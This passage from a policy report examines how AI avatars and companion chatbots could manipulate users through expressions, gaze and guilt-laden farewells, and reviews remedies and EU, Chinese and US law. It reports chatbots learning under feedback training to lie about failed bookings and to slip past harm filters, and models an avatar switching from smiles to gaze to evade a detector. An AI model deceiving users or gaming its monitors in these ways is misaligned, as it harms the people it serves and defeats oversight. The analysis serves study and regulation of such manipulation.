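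An operator could close this route by hiding the commission from the language model as well. The agent would recommend products on their merits, and the shop would show its paid offers in a separate, labelled panel. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) makes a legal argument for a similar separation: conversational agents should keep commercial exchanges clearly apart from personal ones and never slip undisclosed promotion into an affectionate conversation. Operators would lose money by separating the two, because a chatbot that promotes products in conversation sells far more of them than a list does.

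The goal can also enter through training. An expression policy rewarded for sales will learn whichever facial expressions increase sales, even if its inputs contain no information about the sales goal. Blinding the policy to the goal therefore works only if the developer also keeps sales, session length and similar measures out of its reward.

Signs of vulnerability are harder to hide from an avatar, because it needs video of the user's face to nod at the right moment, and that video may also show that the user is lonely or frightened. Removing explicit labels isn't enough. Williams and colleagues found that even when their chatbot's input no longer described some users as gullible, it learned to use other clues to single out those who rewarded harmful answers. They also observed that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in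 general. This is a reason to train an avatar's facial expressions on feedback from raters the agent has no information about.

A developer could give an agent only the information that turn-taking requires, such as whether the user is speaking, has paused or is looking at the screen. Beyond Presence, a company that makes avatars, says that its agents never infer emotions or intentions from a user's face or voice, even when they have a camera. This restriction would stop an agent from exploiting a frightened look, but also from comforting the person. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify in a single model that takes in raw video, because such a model can respond to a frown without labelling it.

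### Penalising detected manipulation

A developer could also run a detector over the agent's behaviour during training and penalise whatever it flags. Researchers have studied this remedy more closely than any other in text, with discouraging results.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check conversations before their chatbot learned from them. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the flagged conversations as examples of what to avoid, instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining them did not help. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to put users off travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted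 to visit New York in such weather, a question that contained no false statement for the filter to catch.

Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. But the models scored better on standard safety tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

An avatar penalised for one manipulative expression can switch to another that the detector misses. Suppose an avatar sells a sponsored product to 50% of customers with a neutral face, 58% with a warm smile and 56% with a long look at the product. Doing both looks overacted and sells no more than the smile alone. An avatar trained on sales will learn to smile. The developer then adds a penalty for smiling at sponsored products, equal to the reward for five percentage points of sales. The smile now scores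 53 and the long look 56, so training favours the look. The detector no longer finds suspicious smiles, but the avatar has kept six of the eight percentage points it gained by smiling.

Penalizing an avatar's smiles can lead it to use gaze instead, because one cue can substitute for the other. If gaze had no effect on sales, the penalty would only remove the smiles. Gaze reliably shifts attention, but its effect on choice is uncertain, so nobody knows how much more the avatar would learn to use it. The avatar may be more likely to change when it smiles, because a detector that only counts smiles would miss a smile being moved to the moment the customer decides.

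A penalty based on an agent's effects on people would be harder to evade. Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative tactics separately from their effects and found that more tactics did not reliably mean more influence. A developer who penalises a list of tactics might therefore remove the clumsy ones that don't work. The developer could instead show some customers the trained face and others a neutral face speaking the same words, then penalise the agent when the trained face leads people to worse choices. But each comparison takes hundreds of people, and training needs many thousands of comparisons, so such experiments are more practical as a check on the finished agent than as a source of reward.

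### Limits built into the design

Some limits don't depend on training. The clearest is a rule against pleading when a user leaves. Once a user asks to cancel or says goodbye, the software could restrict the avatar to a few expressions, such as an attentive face, a nod and a brief smile. This rule is easy to test because the user's action triggers it, so no one has to judge what an expression means. An inspector could press the cancel button a thousand times and check that only the permitted expressions appear.

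The rule could miss some manipulation. A full-duplex agent might notice a user glancing at the clock and look sad before the user says anything, when the rule does not yet apply. Or it might keep a calm face while pleading in words. The rule could also be too strict for a health agent, which should be able to look worried if a patient wants to stop an essential medicine. Its operator would need a narrow exception and a record of when the agent used it.

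Designers can let users adjust how expressive an agent is. Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, in which the user sets how a robot behaves, from personalisation, in which the robot adapts its behaviour automatically. Customisation is easier to understand because the behaviour changes only when the user changes it. A person could ask for a plainer face while shopping and a livelier one while learning Spanish. However, Andriella and colleagues warn that adjusting settings takes effort and disadvantages people who lack time, confidence or technical skill. The default, which the operator chooses, therefore matters a great deal.

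A lonely user might also set an agent's warmth to its maximum. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) reports that participants from companies, universities and civil society at a Stanford workshop in November 2025 disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, and about when protecting adults becomes paternalism. They agreed more that companions should give people practice in human contact, not replace it. The workshop's report also recommends that companies resist incentives to maximise engagement, which would remove one of the rewards most likely to produce an adoring gaze.

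Disclosure is the most common limit and probably the weakest. Experiments with avatars have found little sign that an AI label changes what people intend to do. According to Tech Policy Press, legal duties to disclose may lapse once it is obvious that a companion isn't human, and people who use companions usually know that already. Shoppers could use a notice that the avatar earns a commission on one of two vacuum cleaners. Operators could show it on screen when the avatar makes its recommendation, which is when its face is most likely to influence them.

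### What companies have promised

Nuance Labs published limits for Emma at its release and called them a starting point. Early users had told the company that Emma was amazing and a little unsettling. Emma and the company's other personas never claim to be human, and Nuance Labs refuses developers' instructions that would make a persona do so or pose as a real person or company. Reed (2026) reports in *Emma Ai* that the company also says it will not clone anyone without clear permission. The service is for adults only, and Skinner reports that it is closed to residents of Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Texas and Quebec.

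These limits on fraud and impersonation are worthwhile, but they govern only who Emma appears to be and who may talk to it. A persona could follow all of them and still look hurt when a customer cancels, or smile only at sponsored products. In *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, Jalloh (2026) expects such personas to move into customer service, teaching apps and advertisements. The risk would then grow, because people would encounter them without seeking them out. Jalloh also notes that Emma can talk about what the user's camera shows, so it has access to the reactions that a manipulative agent would need.

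Emma's design may offer more protection than the published rules. Nuance Labs says it made Emma willing to disagree because it was concerned that preference data reward agreement and make most AI too agreeable. Training on such data could also teach an agent to flatter users with its facial expressions. Emma has a single temperament, which leaves less room for expressions that adapt to each user's weak points. But the company says that its staff craft Emma's small mannerisms and train them in, and users cannot know what that training rewarded.

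Beyond Presence also puts most of its effort into making clear that a face is artificial. It advises customers to use wording such as "You are speaking with an AI avatar", since a brand name alone is generally not enough. It puts a visible watermark on generated videos by default, plans a hidden one for all its avatars, and sends a signed record with each session marking the video as AI-generated. Its rule against inferring emotions goes further, because it limits what the agent can use against viewers, while the other measures only inform them.

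The large AI laboratories set rules for the companies that build on their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers developers and the people who use their products, with further guidelines for consumer chatbots and products that serve minors. Anthropic can restrict or cut off customers who break it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow similar penalties. Such rules would be difficult to apply to an avatar's facial expressions when the laboratory supplies and can monitor the words but another company's software draws the face. A transcript of a polite cancellation would not show that the avatar looked close to tears, so only the avatar's maker or operator could enforce a rule against that expression.

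Rules about content can also fail to prevent dependence, because a companion can decline every forbidden topic and still be hard to leave. The European consumer organisation BEUC tested three companion products for *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). It judged that Replika had strong guardrails but still fostered dependency, while Character AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections.

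### What a blank face would cost

Giving an agent no expressions would avoid most of these problems but create others, because people don't treat a blank face as neutral. Students much preferred an interviewer who moved normally to one who sat still, and viewers found a frozen avatar less humanlike than one whose face they couldn't see clearly. Someone describing a bereavement to a motionless face would probably think it cold. A blank face also hides useful information. In the insurance example, the agent's hesitant look gives the customer a reason to get a second opinion. Without it, the customer would have only the words, which may sound more certain than they should.

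Expressive agents may help in teaching and care, though the evidence is mixed. Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from the same tutoring by voice or on a screen, and other research in which patients followed instructions better with a robot than with a tablet. Both results concern physical presence, so they don't show that smiles or gestures made the difference. Lim's livelier virtual health coach did not produce more rapport or stronger intentions than the still one. An operator who wants an expressive coach should therefore test whether the expressions help, in addition to any inspector's test for harm.

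Some uses of embodied agents depend on emotional expressions. NYU Steinhardt's *How an AI Avatar Will Help Social Work Students* describes another AI character called Emma, a 20-year-old whose depression has returned after a breakup. Social work students practise counselling her in virtual reality, and she is agreeable or defensive depending on what they say. Her simulated distress may well make a student feel guilty about a clumsy question. But the students know why she looks upset, they are there to learn how to respond, and nobody profits if they give in to her. A ban on all sad faces would end this exercise, but a narrower rule against showing them when a user tries to cancel a service would not.

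## Where could this do harm, and what do laws already forbid?

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a case in which an AI agent manipulated someone through its expression, gaze or gestures. The documented harm comes from chatbots that manipulate people in text and from criminals who disguise themselves with synthetic faces. Expressive agents could add to this harm in sales, companionship, fraud and political campaigning, and the law treats these uses very differently.

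### A sales avatar or shop robot

A shop gains if its avatar or robot gets customers to spend more, and a brand may pay the shop to favour its products. The customers most exposed to manipulation are probably those who know little about the product and rely on the agent to compare it with others. A poor choice of loan could cost them far more than a poor choice of vacuum cleaner.

Robots already work in shops. Iwasaki, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptive Recommendation Robot*, put the humanoid robot Pepper in a Kyoto spice shop, where an experimenter secretly operated it. Customers looked at Pepper for an average of 0.9 seconds when it faced forward and described products on a shelf they weren't looking at, and 1.9 seconds when it looked in the same direction as they did and described the products in front of them. The average was 2.7 seconds when it also spoke as soon as they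 turned to another shelf.

In a second experiment, Pepper invited customers to pick up a product, because people who handle a product are more likely to buy it. When Pepper invited groups as they leaned in to look at something, 7 of 11 (64%) picked something up. When it invited them as they came near or first looked at a product, 15 of 30 (50%) did. The researchers did no significance test, and if one fewer of the 11 groups had picked something up, the 64% would have been 55%.

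The experiments suggest that a robot gets more attention when it responds to what customers are looking at. They don't show that its own gaze or gestures increase sales, because in the first experiment Pepper's gaze and words changed together, and in the second only the timing and wording of its invitation changed. The best evidence of an AI system steering shoppers to sponsored products still comes from text chatbots.

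### A companion that discourages leaving

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their makers gain when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user 200 times on each of six apps, each time exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two coders checked whether the companion's reply was manipulative, for example because it appealed to guilt or ignored the goodbye.

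The rate of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%.

To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat by text with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person received one of six replies, and could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes:

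| Companion's reply | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user is leaving without answering | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 |

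All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly one, but those who stayed had not necessarily changed their minds. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. Statistically, curiosity explained some of the extra time after the hint of one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of either.

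This study covered only text, so it doesn't show whether a sad face would keep anyone from leaving. Participants had also just met the companion, and guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to it every evening for a year. But the results suggest that an expectant look could work better than a sad one. An avatar that raised its eyebrows and drew a breath as the user reached for the exit button would seem to have one more thing to say. Nobody appears to have tested either expression.

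Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer the subtler tactic. In another experiment, people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The needy reply scored 70 out of 100, a neutral one 46, and the hint of one more thing 43. A company responding to complaints might therefore drop the pleading and keep the hint.

In the Stanford report of September 2026, which draws partly on a study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, Linthicum and co-authors also describe possible benefits of AI companions, including less loneliness, practice in social skills and support for people with few alternatives. They describe dependency, isolation and manipulation as well, and treat the overall effect as an open question. Anthropic, whose assistant Claude some people use as a companion, co-organised the workshop behind the report. Linthicum and co-authors call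 companionship a "mode of use" because people also grow attached to general assistants. A law limited to products sold as companions would therefore miss part of the problem.

Children and socially isolated people are probably most at risk. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate text conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company in 2024, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Studies of children's trust in robots are too small to show whether a face would have made such a relationship more dangerous.

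Simulations of dead relatives could also be used to advertise to bereaved people. In 2024 Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, researchers at Cambridge, imagined a service that simulates a user's dead grandmother and has her recommend a food delivery company. The recommendation might be harder to refuse if the simulation had her face and smile, though this too is untested.

### A scam call with a synthetic face

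Stone (2026), in *Deepfake Crypto Scams*, describes a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. Victims first got a text from a stranger who said she had added the wrong number. She later appeared on video calls with an AI-generated face and persuaded them to invest through a fake cryptocurrency platform. Police said the ring took more than $46 million.

Scammers used to avoid video calls because showing their faces would expose them. According to *Don't be fooled by scammer deepfakes* (St. Clair, 2026), many now use real-time deepfakes to take on a friendlier face. This puts people who treat a video call as proof of identity in more danger than before. INTERPOL (2026) warns of calls from a supposed relative in trouble or a supposed colleague who wants a bank transfer, and of online romances that seem genuine. Lonely people are an obvious target for the romances, and older people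 for calls from a "grandchild".

The size of the problem is uncertain. Stone reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. Live synthetic faces account for only an unknown share of those losses, which also include cloned voices and fake celebrity endorsements. But the figures leave out victims who never realised that AI was involved.

In a typical live face swap, software copies a human caller's expressions onto another face. The AI provides the false identity, but the criminal still makes the expressions, so this is not yet an embodied agent manipulating someone by itself. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in written scams. At a security conference in August, Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated software that drafts replies to victims and clones voices. He stressed that it assists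 human scammers, many of them trafficked workers, rather than automating the scam.

A full-duplex avatar could replace the human caller in a scam, which would let one criminal run many calls at once. The synthetic face probably helps make a false identity believable, but nobody has compared the same scam with different facial expressions.

### A political canvasser

A candidate, a party or a foreign government could gain from an avatar that talks to voters one at a time. Campaigns have already tried parts of this. In South Korea's 2022 presidential election, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign used an avatar of him that answered voters' questions with lines written by his staff. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic congressional candidate in Pennsylvania, used an AI telephone caller named Ashley, which was given a robotic voice so that people would know it was an AI.

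Ashley had no face, and nobody has measured whether the Korean avatar's expressions won votes. In experiments, AI systems persuaded people through text better than professional canvassers did, so a campaign might gain little by adding a face. Undecided voters who know little about a candidate are probably the most susceptible, because they responded most to a candidate's face blended with their own.

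Manipulation is also harder to expose when it happens in a private conversation. Journalists and opponents can replay a television advertisement, but not the expressions an avatar showed each voter.

### The European ban on manipulation

The ban on manipulation in the European Union's AI Act could apply to all these uses. The ban, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025 to companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, adopted two days later, explains how the Commission interprets the ban but doesn't bind the courts. An AI system breaks the rule only if it uses a certain kind of technique, the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, and the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

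The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques include images or sounds too brief or subtle to notice. The Commission also includes misdirection, drawing people's attention to one thing so that they don't notice another. The sales robot's glance at the more expensive vacuum cleaner fits this description if the shopper doesn't realise its effect.

A sad face is visible, not subliminal, so it would have to count as manipulative or deceptive to fall under the EU AI Act's ban on such techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament pressed for the other two. The Commission now accepts that a technique can be manipulative even if people notice it, as long as they can't control or resist its effect. A false look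 of concern might count as deceptive, because it gives misleading information about whose interests the agent serves.

The Commission illustrates these techniques with flashed images, background sounds and false statements, but gives no example of a robot's gaze or an avatar's expression. It warns that virtual reality increases the risk of subliminal manipulation. One of its examples of psychological harm is a companion app that uses "emotional cues" to make people dependent on it.

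Manipulation can be illegal even if nobody planned it. The Commission expressly includes systems that learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them. An avatar might learn to look hurt in this way. The Commission makes an exception for incidental behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but a developer who trained an avatar's expressions to increase sales and never tested the result would struggle to claim it. The exemption for laboratory research doesn't cover testing manipulative expressions on real customers.

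The technique must **materially distort** people's behaviour, which means it must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Authorities usually consider the average person in the group that the system affects, but they can look at one individual if the manipulation was tailored to that person. They can act before the effect occurs if it is likely.

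**The harm must be significant** for each individual, and it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. This is the hardest condition for most nonverbal cues to meet. If an avatar's smile led a million customers to overspend by €5 each, the company would gain €5 million, but perhaps no customer would have suffered significant harm. The case against an AI companion could be stronger, because the Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time.

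Applied to the four uses, the conditions might work out like this:

| Use | Banned technique? | Material distortion? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot glances at the dearer vacuum cleaner | Probably | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Companion looks hurt whenever a dependent user tries to leave | Probably | Possibly | Possibly, as dependence grows |
| Scammer appears as a relative on a video call | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the loss is serious |
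| Canvasser adapts its expressions to each voter | Possibly | Doubtful | Hard to show |

Breaching the bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe. Borderline uses of gaze are therefore unlikely to be among the first cases.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. This could protect children and older people. Loneliness and grief are not on the list, so a lonely 40-year-old would usually have to rely on the general ban.

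The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July but left the manipulation ban in force. It also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December.

### Reading emotions and disclosing AI

In workplaces and schools, the AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. An avatar that tutors pupils in class therefore may not infer from their faces that they are bored. Elsewhere the Act classes these systems as "high-risk", along with systems meant to influence how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, but the July amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial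 Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new date.

Whether these rules apply to an avatar like Emma may depend on how its model works. Under the Act's preamble, detecting a frown or a smile is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A pipeline that labels a frown as doubt would clearly count as emotion recognition, but a full-duplex model that responds to a frown without producing any label is harder to classify.

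These rules limit what an agent may read in a person's face, but not what it may show on its own face. An avatar can look hurt at everyone who cancels without recognising anyone's emotions.

Disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the Baltic law firm COBALT. Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and those who use the systems must disclose deepfakes and emotion recognition, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* summarises. Synthetic media generators already on the market had until 2 December to add marks that software can detect, according to AKOS.

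These duties wouldn't reveal that an avatar smiles only at sponsored products, and a scammer using an avatar to pose as someone's grandson won't label it. Honest campaigns will have to identify their avatars, and EU rules on political advertising also require a label naming the sponsor, but viewers won't learn from either notice why the avatar looked worried when it mentioned taxes.

Since January 2024, South Korea has banned realistic AI-generated video and audio in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. The ban applies without proof that a voter was misled, even if a candidate consents to the use of their own likeness.

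### Rules for companions in China and the United States

In July 2026 China introduced rules to limit emotional dependence on AI, aimed especially at companions with humanlike personas. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, reports that the rules ban minors from having relationships with AI and require companies to alert a user's emergency contact if the user seems to be in a mental health crisis. One motive is the falling birth rate, since officials worry that people attached to a chatbot won't marry. That worry would apply even to a user who made a free and well-informed choice to love an avatar.

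China's internet regulator published a draft of the rules in December 2025. The draft covered emotional interaction through text, images, audio and video, and prohibited companion providers from obstructing users who want to leave. It fits the case of an agent that looks sad when a user tries to leave better than the European ban does, because it addresses the moment of leaving and doesn't require significant harm. A company could still argue that a sad expression doesn't obstruct anyone.

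New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires reminders that the companion is not human. California requires companies to disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. For users known to be minors, it also requires regular reminders and limits on sexual content. California's law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover an ordinary sales avatar.

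An early version of California's bill would have restricted AI companions' use of rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that provision. An adoring gaze that appears only now and then is a reward of this kind, but the law as passed deals with disclosures to users and a few kinds of dangerous content.

### Consumer protection law

Ordinary consumer law may be more useful against a sales avatar than the AI Act. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities need to show only that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's purchasing decision, not that it causes significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a distorting way. An avatar that smiles only for sponsored products could therefore be illegal if the smile hides a commercial motive and affects what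 people buy.

The directive also bans aggressive practices, including undue influence and disproportionate barriers to ending a contract. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. An avatar that looks frightened when a customer says no does not explicitly say this, so the authorities would have to use the more general ban and show that the look was likely to affect the customer's decision.

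In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, so the unfairness test is better suited than the AI Act to an avatar that slightly overcharges a million customers.

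The FTC has used general law against manipulative design before. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. That month, the FTC also ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. But consumer law in both places concerns trade, so it largely doesn't cover a canvasser that manipulates voters.

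### A look leaves little evidence

Investigators can reproduce a misleading cancellation page, and De Freitas and colleagues could sort 1,200 chatbot replies because they had the text of each one. But an avatar's hurt look may last a second, appear to only one customer and leave no trace in a transcript. The customer may remember feeling bad about leaving without knowing why.

Even a recording wouldn't prove that a sales target caused the look or that the look changed the customer's mind. To prove both, a regulator would need a goal-swap test and a large experiment. The AI Act's record-keeping duties won't help for another year, and they won't cover a shopping avatar that doesn't count as high-risk.

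Recording every conversation in full would create another danger, because the video would show the faces and homes of people talking about private matters. An operator could instead keep only the avatar's side of the video, along with its goal at the time and the model version. An inspector could then search for moments when the avatar looked sad as a customer tried to cancel, without seeing any customers.

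### Does this need a new law?

Existing law prohibits the worst cases. Fraud is a crime with or without a synthetic face, and the difficulty is catching people who work across borders. Courts can also adapt existing law to AI, as in Setzer's case, where a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could go ahead, treating the Character.AI app as a product for that purpose. Advocates of relying on general law can add that most experiments have found small or uncertain effects from expressions, and that a badly drafted rule could also forbid justified ones, such as a health coach's look of worry. Europe has already postponed its high-risk duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and another law would need the same inspectors.

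The argument for new rules is strongest where nobody suffers one large, provable loss. Lonely adults might lose a little time every evening, shoppers might overpay by a few euros, and voters might never learn what made them change their minds. A rule could forbid particular conduct without requiring proof of serious harm. European law already does this by banning all subliminal techniques in television advertising, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes.

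The AI Act's new ban on intimate images offers another model for regulation. It covers even systems sold for other purposes if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can test this by running the system, without having to find a victim first. A similar rule could cover an avatar that reliably looks hurt when users try to leave or smiles more at products that pay a commission.

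The comparison is limited because a non-consensual intimate image is harmful in itself and a smile is not. A rule on facial expressions would have to specify the situations in which they are likely to distort a decision, and the easiest to define is a user leaving a service. Requiring agents to say a plain goodbye at that point would burden honest companies very little. The EU can regularly consider such a rule, since the Act requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review.

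For sales, the better first step would be to require operators to keep the avatar's video and let regulators test the avatar, because general consumer law probably covers the conduct but regulators lack the evidence to enforce it. Political canvassing is harder to regulate because a ban on persuasive expressions would restrict speech that human candidates use every day. There is a better case for requiring campaigns to keep copies of what their avatars showed voters, so that others can examine them.
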